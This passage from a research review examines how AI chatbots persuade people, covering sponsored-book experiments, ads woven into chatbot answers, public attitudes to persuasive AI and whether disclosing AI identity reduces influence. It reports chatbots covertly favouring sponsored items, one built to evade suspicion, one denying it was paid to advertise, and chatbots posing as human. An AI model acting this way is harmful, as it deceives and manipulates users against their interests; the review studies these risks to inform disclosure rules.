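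The chatbot's methods may explain why so few people noticed. It praised sponsored books lavishly and tied them to the person's tastes, but it also added caveats to the other books or gave them flat, brief descriptions. A shopper who reads a dull description can't easily tell that the chatbot could have written a better one. In the persuading version, the description of a sponsored book was 67 words longer on average. Caveats and dull descriptions for the other books predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics in response to each shopper.

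The stakes were low, since the books cost only $7.40 on average, yet more than 60% of people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen. Many probably had weak preferences, which would have made them easy to steer. The sponsored books were also chosen at random from the closest matches to each request, and people in all five groups were about equally confident that their book suited them. People might be harder to steer toward a bad loan, but a chatbot that succeeded would do them more harm.

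### Did the warning and label help?

With the warning and label, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, 5.7 percentage points fewer than without them. Salvi and colleagues report that this difference is not significant after correcting for their ten comparisons between groups (*p* = 0.47), but this doesn't rule out an effect of the disclosure.

The researchers' 95% interval for the difference between the labelled chatbot and the persuading one runs from −12.6 to 1.1 points, or from −15.2 to 3.8 when corrected for multiple comparisons. The disclosure might have had no effect, or it might have removed more than a third of the 34.4 points that persuasion added. The best single estimate is that it removed about a sixth. The researchers had planned the study to detect differences of around 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

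The persuading chatbot ran in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, so the two groups came from separate rounds of recruitment. Differences between those rounds could have hidden or exaggerated part of the disclosure's effect. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the label.

The researchers' broader conclusion, that this kind of disclosure is far from sufficient, is better supported. Even at the favourable end of the interval, nearly half of the shoppers would have chosen a sponsored book, compared with about a quarter when the chatbot was neutral.

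It is less clear how well the disclosure informed people. Only 39.9% said they had noticed bias, even though the label was on the screen throughout. But the survey had no question about whether people had seen the label, and someone might have read "Sponsored", understood it and still thought the recommendations fair. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. In some conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

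### What subtlety costs, and what people do when they find out

The chatbot that avoided suspicion was much less persuasive than the version that promoted sponsored books openly. It got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book, 20.5 percentage points less than the open version, so it kept only about 40% of the increase that open persuasion had produced. It used fewer caveats, tied the books to people's tastes less often, and described sponsored and other books at more similar length. The share of people who noticed bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate with the search page.

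The book experiment only partly supports Velez and colleagues' view that companies are easier to catch when they push harder. Pushing harder produced far more sponsored choices, but more than three quarters of people still noticed nothing. A seller worried only about its current customers noticing would have little reason to be subtle, though one that feared journalists or regulators might push less and accept a smaller effect.

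At the end, the researchers told everyone about the sponsorship and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. In the group with the undisguised persuading chatbot, 26 people, or roughly one in six of those who had kept the book, switched to the dollar, and five switched the other way. The share fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and the drop with the search page was small enough to be chance.

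Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbot had created real conviction, because most people who wanted their book still wanted it after learning how they had come to choose it. That is plausible for those people, but they were a minority from the start. The people who took the dollar both times had no other way to show whether they minded. The result for the labelled group is more revealing, because its members had known about the promotion all along, yet their keep rate fell as much as the others'. Either they learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the label, as the researchers think, or hearing the experiment described as a study of manipulation put some people off.

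### Advertisements woven into answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, put advertisements into tasks where people have less reason to expect them than when shopping, such as planning meals and writing cover letters. Their 179 participants, who believed the study was about the chatbot's personality, used a version without advertisements, one that worked them into its answers, or one that also added a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. The advertising could be quite intrusive. One teacher's cover letter included a sentence about using Canva, a design tool, to make classroom materials.

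Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One person noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed the chatbot had picked them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertising links for references. With GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models in the study, people rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Each group had only about 30 people per model, so this ranking is uncertain, but the results showed no sign of widespread suspicion.

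About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link said they did not notice it, and only four people clicked on it. This is better evidence that a label can fail to inform people than the book experiment, because the question was about the label itself rather than about bias. But the label was a small link in a corner, and a clearer mark next to the advertised product might do better. People were more inclined to bring up the advertising in the conversation. About 18 asked the chatbot about it, and several told it to stop. When one person asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no.

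Companies are already putting ads in and around chatbots. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), an article on the same experiment, reports that Microsoft began running them in Bing Chat, now Copilot, in 2023 and that Google and OpenAI have since experimented with them. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads to show them on Facebook and Instagram. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) adds the search company Perplexity and Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, to the list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling", but by May 2026 the company was introducing ads in ChatGPT.

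Tang and Shin say that US regulations require labels such as "ad" or "sponsored", and that Amazon, Google and other large platforms use them. OpenAI has said that it will not let advertisements alter ChatGPT's replies. The book experiment suggests that this promise may matter more than the label. Putting sponsored books first barely changed what people chose, whereas letting the sponsorship shape the chatbot's descriptions more than doubled how often people chose sponsored books. But users would struggle to tell from their own conversations whether a company was keeping such a promise. As Salvi and colleagues point out, an auditor would need access to the system's instructions and logs.

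## How do people trust and judge AI systems that try to persuade them?

Most people dislike the idea of an AI trying to change their minds, yet an AI can change their minds even when they can see what it is doing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, people who had the openly persuasive conversation about basic income rated their chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them, and 1.28 standard deviations more biased, than people who chatted with an AI about autumn rated theirs. Those are enormous differences for a survey experiment, yet the conversation still changed people's views. (These are averages, so the people who moved furthest may not be the ones who found it most biased.)

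Someone can think that a campaign shouldn't use a chatbot to win them over and still find the chatbot's argument about taxes convincing. So legislators can't assume that people who object to an AI persuader will resist its arguments.

### The persuasion penalty and the AI penalty

People might object to a persuasive AI agent because it persuades or because it is an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) separated the two objections in an experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each person named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then imagined that a campaign on the opposite side had contacted them about it.

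The researchers randomly varied whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot made contact, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. In the informational versions, the campaigner or chatbot shared information, answered questions and let the person decide what to think. In the persuasive versions, the campaigner or chatbot tried to change the person's opinion by using persuasion techniques and adapting arguments to what the person said.

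Participants then rated the outreach on 7-point scales. The persuasion penalty is how much worse they rated persuasive outreach than informational outreach, averaged over the human and AI versions. The AI penalty is how much worse they rated a chatbot than a human, averaged over both purposes.

| Outcome | Persuasive vs informational, US | Persuasive vs informational, UK | AI vs human, US | AI vs human, UK |
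|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | −0.18 (n.s.) | −0.23 | +0.02 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Perceived positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid such campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

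The three differences marked "n.s." are not statistically significant. The 95% intervals extend between 0.11 and 0.19 points on either side of each estimate.

Most of these effects are moderate, at around half a point on a scale from 1 to 7. As reactance theory predicts, the largest is the effect of persuasive intent on how much people felt the outreach threatened their freedom, at about half a standard deviation in the US.

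Using an AI had much less effect on that outcome and more on whether people found the outreach acceptable and what they thought of the organisation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch infer that people have a separate objection to sending a machine to a voter. In an unplanned analysis of responses to a single statement, "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate", the AI penalty was larger than the persuasion penalty in both countries.

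People were no less interested in talking to the chatbot than to the human. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that few people wanted to talk to an opposing campaign at all, so interest could not fall much. This isn't very convincing, because average interest was 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK, well above the bottom of the scale. Whatever the reason, a campaign that tracks only how many people reply to its chatbot could miss the damage to its reputation.

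### Do the two penalties add up?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch predicted that the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade would make each other worse, since a machine trying to persuade you might seem especially calculating. They found no sign of this in either country. In the UK, the penalties partly offset each other on four of the six outcomes. For example, using an AI worsened British views of the organisation by about 0.63 points when the outreach was informational, but only about 0.33 points when it was persuasive. The AI penalty on perceived positive impact shrank from about 0.5 points to 0.1.

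The penalties may partly offset each other in both countries. The researchers conclude that they add up in the US, where none of the six interactions was significant. That conclusion is shaky because all six US estimates lean in the same direction as the British ones, and even the largest gap between the countries is small enough to be chance.

The effects don't cancel out, though. In both countries, people rated the acceptability of a human sharing information at about 4.2 out of 7 on average, and that of a chatbot trying to persuade at about 3.1. Because the effects partly offset each other, an organisation has the most to lose from switching to AI when its outreach is otherwise inoffensive, as with a civic group that only wants to inform people.

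The AI penalty on avoiding such campaigns was larger among people who considered AI riskier, growing by 0.20 points in both countries for each extra point on a 7-point scale of perceived risk. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more interested in talking to the chatbot, perhaps because arguing with a machine is less awkward.

These people were all reacting to a short description, and a real chatbot might charm or irritate them more. The campaign also always opposed them on an issue they cared about, which probably made the persuasion penalty larger than it would be on a minor issue. The persuasive description mentioned techniques and tailored arguments as well as intent, so a plain statement that a chatbot supports a certain policy might put people off less. Experiments that change only whether people believe they are talking to an AI test the AI penalty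 more directly.

### Do people punish the sponsor?

People can think worse of an unnamed organisation more easily than they can abandon their own party. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, asked how they would react if they discovered that a campaign had used AI to write its websites, advertising and canvassing scripts. 44.7% said they would be less likely to support the candidate, 11.0% more likely, and 44.3% said it would make no difference.

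People often mispredict their own reactions, and an earlier experiment suggests that they do so here. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, told some of their 4,451 American participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates and told others nothing. Democrats and Republicans who read about their own side's deception recognised it as a violation of campaign norms but didn't rate their party any lower, and independents didn't rate either party lower. Equivalence tests ruled out substantial changes in every group.

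Deception is a worse offence than using AI to draft a website, so Verasight's 44.7% is probably far too high as a forecast. Having to disclose its use of AI may therefore do little to deter an established party. A little-known charity or company could have more to lose, because people have no long-standing loyalty to it.

### What changes trust, and does trust matter?

People become harder to persuade when they think an AI is politically against them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject (for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves). ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to talk each of them out of it over three rounds of conversation.

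Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read a general note about bias that AI companies try to correct. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The researchers strengthened this warning for one of them by adding a photograph of Sam Altman beside a politician from that party.

Among people who saw the blank screen, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1% with the stronger warning. People who saw the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more, but they weren't noticeably more dismissive.

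The stronger warning lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations, and it reduced persuasion by about the same amount whether or not people had trusted AI beforehand. The warning therefore seems to have worked mainly by getting people to argue. ChatGPT still kept nearly three quarters of its influence.

It is doubtful that telling people a model is biased protects them. Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans read that it leaned left, but both groups then talked to the same model. An accusation of bias can evidently make people harder to persuade whether or not it is accurate. Here, it mostly stopped people from accepting a correction.

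#### Conversational style and false health advice

A chatty style can make people too trusting. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it a question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the information more credible when the style was more conversational.

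Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style makes people forget their usual prejudice that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. That is a poor reason to believe a medical claim, such as one about ginger, because being good at reading emotions doesn't make a machine's medical claims more accurate.

The researchers also tested three ways of prompting people to check the answer: a small icon warning that it might be wrong, a verification button that people had to click to continue, and the same button as an option. The icon alone made no difference. People who clicked a button became more sceptical, and nearly half of those given the option clicked it. Those who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start, so the compulsory button is the fairer test. The difference between the icon and the buttons still matters for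 the design of AI labels, because people can see a notice without acting on it.

The AI penalty may also be weaker in health than in politics. Landrum et al. (2026) report that people generally saw AI-generated health advice as competent and legitimate, although they found licensed clinicians more credible. People who were sceptical of traditional medical authority sometimes judged the AI's advice more favourably. A persuasive health agent might therefore have the most influence over these people, which could help or harm them depending on its advice.

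#### Warmth and personalisation

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether a friendly AI that knows a person's interests is more trusted and therefore more persuasive. The study's 407 UK participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, for which experts recommended a budget to cover risks. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered again.

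The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. The warm versions added praise and emojis, and the personalised versions explained points with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies. The neutral version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personalisation made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, but with both it was about as persuasive as the neutral version.

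This pattern needs to be replicated. The sample was only large enough to reliably detect effects somewhat bigger than those the researchers found, so the exact ranking of the four versions could easily change. The researchers suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like sales tactics, or that the analogies diluted the arguments, but they tested neither idea.

Of the people who had first sided with the experts and approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after a short chat with the assistant, whichever version they had. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched the other way. The assistant used no personal information. No group answered twice without talking to the AI, so some people might have changed their minds anyway, but that would hardly explain such a lopsided result. The stakes were imaginary, and neither the experts nor the AI had the right answer.

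Neither warmth nor personalisation detectably changed how much people trusted the assistant. People who considered it more competent lost more confidence in the experts, while those who felt more emotionally comfortable relying on it lost less. Participants who said they knew more about AI considered the assistant less competent, but were more likely to follow its advice when they decided on the budget.

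#### Pessimistic charity agents

People's trust also did not match their behaviour in *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 360 people chatted for three minutes with an AI that was collecting donations for a fictional wildlife charity. The AI had one of eight personalities, which combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational arguments. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

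People trusted the pessimistic agents slightly less, by 0.22 points, and considered them less competent, by 0.37 points. They also felt worse after talking to them, yet donated slightly more money. The difference in donations was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05) and explained about 1% of the variation, so it only weakly supports the researchers' warning that a pessimistic AI could exploit people's low mood. The experiment does suggest that an agent can lose some trust without raising less money.

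When Genç and colleagues compared individuals rather than personalities, each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. But people rated the agent after deciding what to give, so giving more may have led them to rate it more highly. The flood-barrier experiment has the same problem, because it also measured trust after the decision.

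Measuring trust beforehand would be better. In the eight-week experiment, the stealth assistant moved people who already trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). Trust may well help an AI persuade people, but it is a poor measure of whether they are safe. People can even come to trust an AI more after it has promoted a conspiracy theory.

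### What rules do people want?

In a Verasight survey, 73.7% of American respondents said a campaign should always have to disclose that it used AI "to write, edit, or generate campaign messages". Another 9.9% wanted disclosure only for images, video or audio, and 8.0% only for misleading content, while 3.5% opposed any requirement.

In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say it's highly important that their healthcare provider tells them* (2026), most adults likewise called it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them about any use of AI in their care.

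Support for outright limits is also high, but it depends on the use. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 1,082 Americans what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do, giving each person ten items from a longer list. Of those asked, 73% said the tools should not be allowed to "recommend how people should vote", and 8% said they should. For "offer advice on investments and finance", 39% would allow it and 34% would not. Many people also welcome AI help with shopping, since 30% had used AI for product recommendations and another 29% would consider it. But they may not have been thinking of an assistant with a secret sponsor.

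The voting question only roughly measures what people think of persuasive AI agents. It covers a chatbot that gives voters a recommendation when they ask for one, which some people might find useful. It doesn't cover a campaign's chatbot that argues for a policy without telling anyone how to vote.

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people or events, attract even more opposition. The Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Maryland survey of 2,509 Americans, found that 86% favoured a label on publicly distributed deepfake images and videos stating that each one "is not real and was generated by AI". Support was 89% among Republicans and 88% among Democrats. In the same survey, 82% favoured banning campaigns from "using deepfakes in their campaign advertisements". Respondents could only favour or oppose each proposal,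 and they had just read that deepfakes can "look completely real". A question about labelling an honest chatbot might well get a different answer.

Many people seem to object to campaigns using AI to talk to them, even when the AI doesn't deceive anyone. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 1,199 Americans in April 2024 about 15 campaign uses of AI. Of these respondents, 67.7% were worried by campaigns automating their interactions with people, and 63.6% thought this violated campaign norms. The figures for deceptive robocalls were barely higher, at 68.8% and 64.1%. Fewer people, 49.8%, were worried by campaigns using AI to allocate their resources.

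Support for banning AI can also rise quickly after people read about a single misuse. In another experiment, with 1,985 Americans, Jungherr and colleagues asked whether all work on powerful AI, and any use of it, should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". Of those who had read nothing beforehand, 29% agreed, compared with 38% of those who had just read a few sentences about campaigns using AI to deceive voters.

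None of these poll questions were about requiring an AI to tell people what it is trying to persuade them of, or to get their consent before it starts. Legislators can cite the polls to support AI labels and a ban on campaign deepfakes, but the polls don't show that the public wants disclosure of intent or a consent rule.

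## Does telling people they are talking to an AI reduce its influence?

Most Americans want campaigns to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure may not make people much harder to persuade. In most recent experiments on opinions, a written argument or text conversation had about the same effect whether or not researchers said it came from an AI. Experiments from 2019 with sales calls and a cooperation game found that disclosure had much larger effects, and one from 2026 found that an AI label nearly halved a chatbot's effect on belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The results conflict partly because the experiments involved different kinds of decisions, and partly because the researchers told the comparison groups different things.

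### The early evidence

Disclosure had its largest effect in telephone sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers were from a financial services company, according to the journal publisher's announcement (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*). When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

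That is a relative reduction, so a chatbot that would have sold to ten customers in a hundred would sell to about two after disclosure. Disclosure reduced the chatbot's sales to roughly the level of an inexperienced worker. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it, and their calls were much shorter. They also thought it was less knowledgeable and empathetic, though its competence had not changed. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before.

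*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) found a smaller penalty in a game without conversation. Its 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Some played with a human and others with a bot. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

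In a 50-round game, people cooperated in 46% of their decisions with bots and 41% with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined over time. But when a bot's partner knew it was a bot, cooperation was about ten percentage points lower, which eliminated the bot's advantage. This prejudice lasted through all 50 rounds, even though people could see how their partner was behaving. Telling another 190 people that they would be better off treating the bot like a human made no difference.

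The game shows that people are less generous towards a partner they think is a machine, which could matter for a charity's chatbot. But nobody in the game was trying to change anyone's mind, so it doesn't show that people find a machine's arguments weaker.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, tested persuasion with a chatbot that asked 790 online workers to give some of their $2 payment to Save the Children. Half saw the name "Jessie" beside every message and half saw "Jessie (bot)". The label hardly changed what people believed, as 36.1% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)" thought they were talking to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw "Jessie". Shi and colleagues report no significant difference in donations between the two labels across the whole sample.

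The odds of donating did differ by what people believed, and were about 1.6 times as high among those who took Jessie for a human. Among people who believed the label they saw, "Jessie (bot)" reduced the odds by about 40%.

This second analysis is much weaker evidence, because dropping the people who disbelieved the label undoes the random assignment. It compares the third of the "Jessie" group who found the chatbot convincingly human with the nearly two thirds of the "Jessie (bot)" group who did not. A pleasant, fluent conversation probably makes people more likely both to think they talked to a human and to give money. The researchers asked about Jessie's identity only after the conversation, so they can't separate the effect of believing Jessie was human from the effect of the conversation itself. The people least likely to donate were those who saw plain "Jessie" and suspected a bot.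 Shi and colleagues think a bot with a seemingly human identity made them uncomfortable, but if the chatbot kept repeating itself, that could have both made them suspect a bot and made it less persuasive.

### Recent experiments on opinions

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of an AI label on political arguments. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes or importing medicines. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

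The messages moved people's support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Both differences could be due to chance.

Gallegos and colleagues' title is a little too strong, since the label could have reduced persuasion slightly. But judging by the interval, adding a label probably removed no more than about 1.7 points, or 18% of the average shift. They planned the study to detect a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels.

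Here many people did learn something new from the label. Without it, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but it hardly affected people's opinions.

The label's wording may have made the AI more persuasive, because it described the AI as an expert model trained in US policy. A plain "AI-generated" badge might reduce its influence more. Older participants also responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one, although age was one of five characteristics the researchers tested. Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, when people had less experience of AI than they do now.

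Two experiments with chatbots also suggest that disclosure does little to reduce influence. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. It identified itself as an AI to one group and as a human to another. Overall, the conversations moved attitudes by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the difference between the two groups was 0.00. The standard error implies a 95% interval of about ±0.065 points, so disclosure is again unlikely to have changed the chatbot's effect by more than 18%.

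Five weeks later, the difference was still only 0.018 points, but this result is much less precise. The chatbot's effect had shrunk to 0.21 points and a third of the participants had dropped out. Posing as a human could have made the lasting effect up to 45% larger without the study detecting it.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or some other belief that experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to "an expert", without saying outright that the expert was human. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between people told "AI" and people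 told "expert".

Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. It favoured a model without the label by about 518,000 to 1. The rejected model included the chatbot's conversational style and several interactions as well as the label, and the calculation penalised all of these together, so the ratio doesn't measure the evidence against an effect of the label alone.

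In their comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described the expert as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

The researchers conclude that the chatbot persuades through the facts it assembles, so a human who could present the same facts as calmly should be just as persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding is consistent with this, since their campaign chatbot was equally persuasive whether or not people were told it was an AI.

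### Evidence that the label weakens persuasion

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used almost the same method as Boissin and colleagues but got a different result. They recruited British and American adults who had negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Each participant debated that theory with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. Some knew that their partner was an AI, while others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours.

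Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points when people knew they were debating an AI, and by 12.9 points when they thought they were debating a human. The 95% interval for the difference is 2.6 to 9.2 points. The researchers had predicted a larger drop when people knew it was an AI, because they expected people to feel less judged by a machine and see it as more neutral. Instead, people rated the AI as less neutral and as a greater threat to their freedom.

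The true gap between the groups may be smaller than 5.9 points. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, a rule that could only remove people from the human-label group. Those who remained in that group may have been more trusting than average. If confidence among the 87 had fallen by 7.1 points, as it did in the AI group, including them would reduce the gap to about 4 points. If it hadn't fallen at all, the gap would be under 2 points.

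Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found an effect when Boissin and colleagues didn't: people care more about who is speaking when their own health is involved, and people have grown warier of AI. The two studies also used different human identities. Someone who distrusts official accounts of the pandemic may be more open to a student than to "an expert". Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that their three characters might have seemed especially neutral. If so, the effect partly reflects how people respond to students and trainees.

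There is also some evidence of a penalty in health communication. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review article, describes research by Ji and Zhang on messages that correct false health claims. An "AI-written" label made the messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. In cases like these, the label makes people hold on to false beliefs more firmly instead of protecting them.

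### Evidence that people listen more to an AI

In some experiments, people were more receptive when they thought the source was an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes work in which Tomaino and Jung had people discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told each person that their chat partner was either an AI or another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the person's position. People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

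This seems to be because people saw no point in arguing with an AI, whereas arguing with another person might change that person's mind. In pilot studies, they described an AI's position as fixed in advance or said that it couldn't really hold an opinion.

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek tested written messages that opposed the reader's views. Walsh (2025) reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that everyone in each experiment read the same message, but the researchers told some people it came from an AI and others that it came from a human. Across four experiments, people who thought the message came from an AI were more open to it, more willing to share it and look for more information, and less hostile to the other side. These results are consistent with Gallegos and colleagues' finding that the label had little effect on attitudes, because people can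 be willing to hear an argument without accepting it.

Tormala's explanation is that people were more open to the AI partly because they believed it was unbiased and had no intention of persuading them. Both beliefs are false of a persuasive AI agent, so a notice that says only "you are chatting with an AI" could wrongly reassure people about its bias and intent, which are what they most need to know about.

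People's beliefs about an AI can change its influence. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it became less persuasive, and people were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Telling people only that they are talking to an AI leaves them to rely on their own beliefs about it. Some will think of it as a neutral reference tool and others as a machine that makes things up, so similar labels could make an AI more persuasive in one experiment and less persuasive in another.

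### Why do the results differ?

A much larger field experiment, also with phone calls, found a far smaller effect than the sales calls did. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a voice chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers for a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. This counts against one possible explanation for the sales-call result, that people react more strongly to a disclosure over the phone.

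| Experiment | Setting | What the comparison group thought or heard | Effect of saying it was an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Sales call | No disclosure | Purchases down by more than 79.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Call from a freight platform | No disclosure | Responses down by about 11% |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Repeated game | Partner was human | Cooperation down by about 10 percentage points |
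| Shi and colleagues | Charity appeal by text chat | A human name, without "(bot)" | No clear effect on donations |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Written policy message | No label | No clear effect on attitudes |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Text chat about immigration | Chatbot said it was human | No clear effect on attitudes |
| Boissin and colleagues | Text chat about a doubtful belief | Partner was "an expert" | No clear effect on belief |
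| Ballot and colleagues | Text chat about COVID-19 | Partner was a student, journalist or trainee | Belief fell by 5.9 points less |
| Tomaino and Jung | Text chat about everyday opinions | Partner was human | More persuasion |

The relevant comparison group depends on the policy. If a company's chatbot currently says nothing about what it is, the relevant comparison is between an AI label and no label. Gallegos and colleagues make this point about their own study, and their result is closest to zero for this comparison. Ballot and colleagues instead compared an AI that was honest about being one with an AI that posed as a person. Their result is a better guide to the effect of a law that makes AI accounts posing as people reveal what they are, such as the romance agent that passed as human for a week on WhatsApp.

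A disclosure also can't change much if people already know what it says, and nearly everyone who used Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign chatbot knew it was an AI without being told. The customers in the sales experiment presumably didn't suspect they were talking to one. Prior knowledge explains some of the null results for chatbots, but not the one for written messages, because most people hadn't already worked out that an AI wrote them.

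#### The chance to stop listening

A customer who learns that a caller is a machine can hang up, whereas people in a paid survey usually stay to the end. Several findings suggest that this difference affects how much disclosure reduces an AI's influence. Disclosure made the sales calls much shorter, and it had a smaller negative effect when the chatbot had already had time to talk. The truck drivers may have reacted more mildly because the calls were about work they might want.

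Hang-ups don't fully explain the effect, however. Luo and colleagues report that their results hold after accounting for hang-ups. Some customers may have stayed on the line without really listening, but the players in the prisoner's dilemma couldn't avoid their partner, and they still treated a supposed bot worse.

#### Facts and personal appeals

Believing that the speaker is human may also matter more for some kinds of influence than for others. A policy argument can rest on facts that hold whoever presents them, while a sale or a donation depends partly on how someone feels about the person asking. In the charity experiment, personal questions such as "Do you have kids?" were associated with more donations only among people who thought Jessie was human. Gallegos and colleagues likewise expect that labels could reduce persuasion more if AI messages become more personal.

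The immigration experiment counts against this explanation. Its chatbot was instructed to build rapport by showing vulnerability and to respond to people's emotions with compassion, yet it was just as persuasive when it disclosed that it was an AI. Personal appeals from a disclosed AI may still work less well when the aim is to get money, but no experiment here isolates this effect.

#### Changing attitudes to AI

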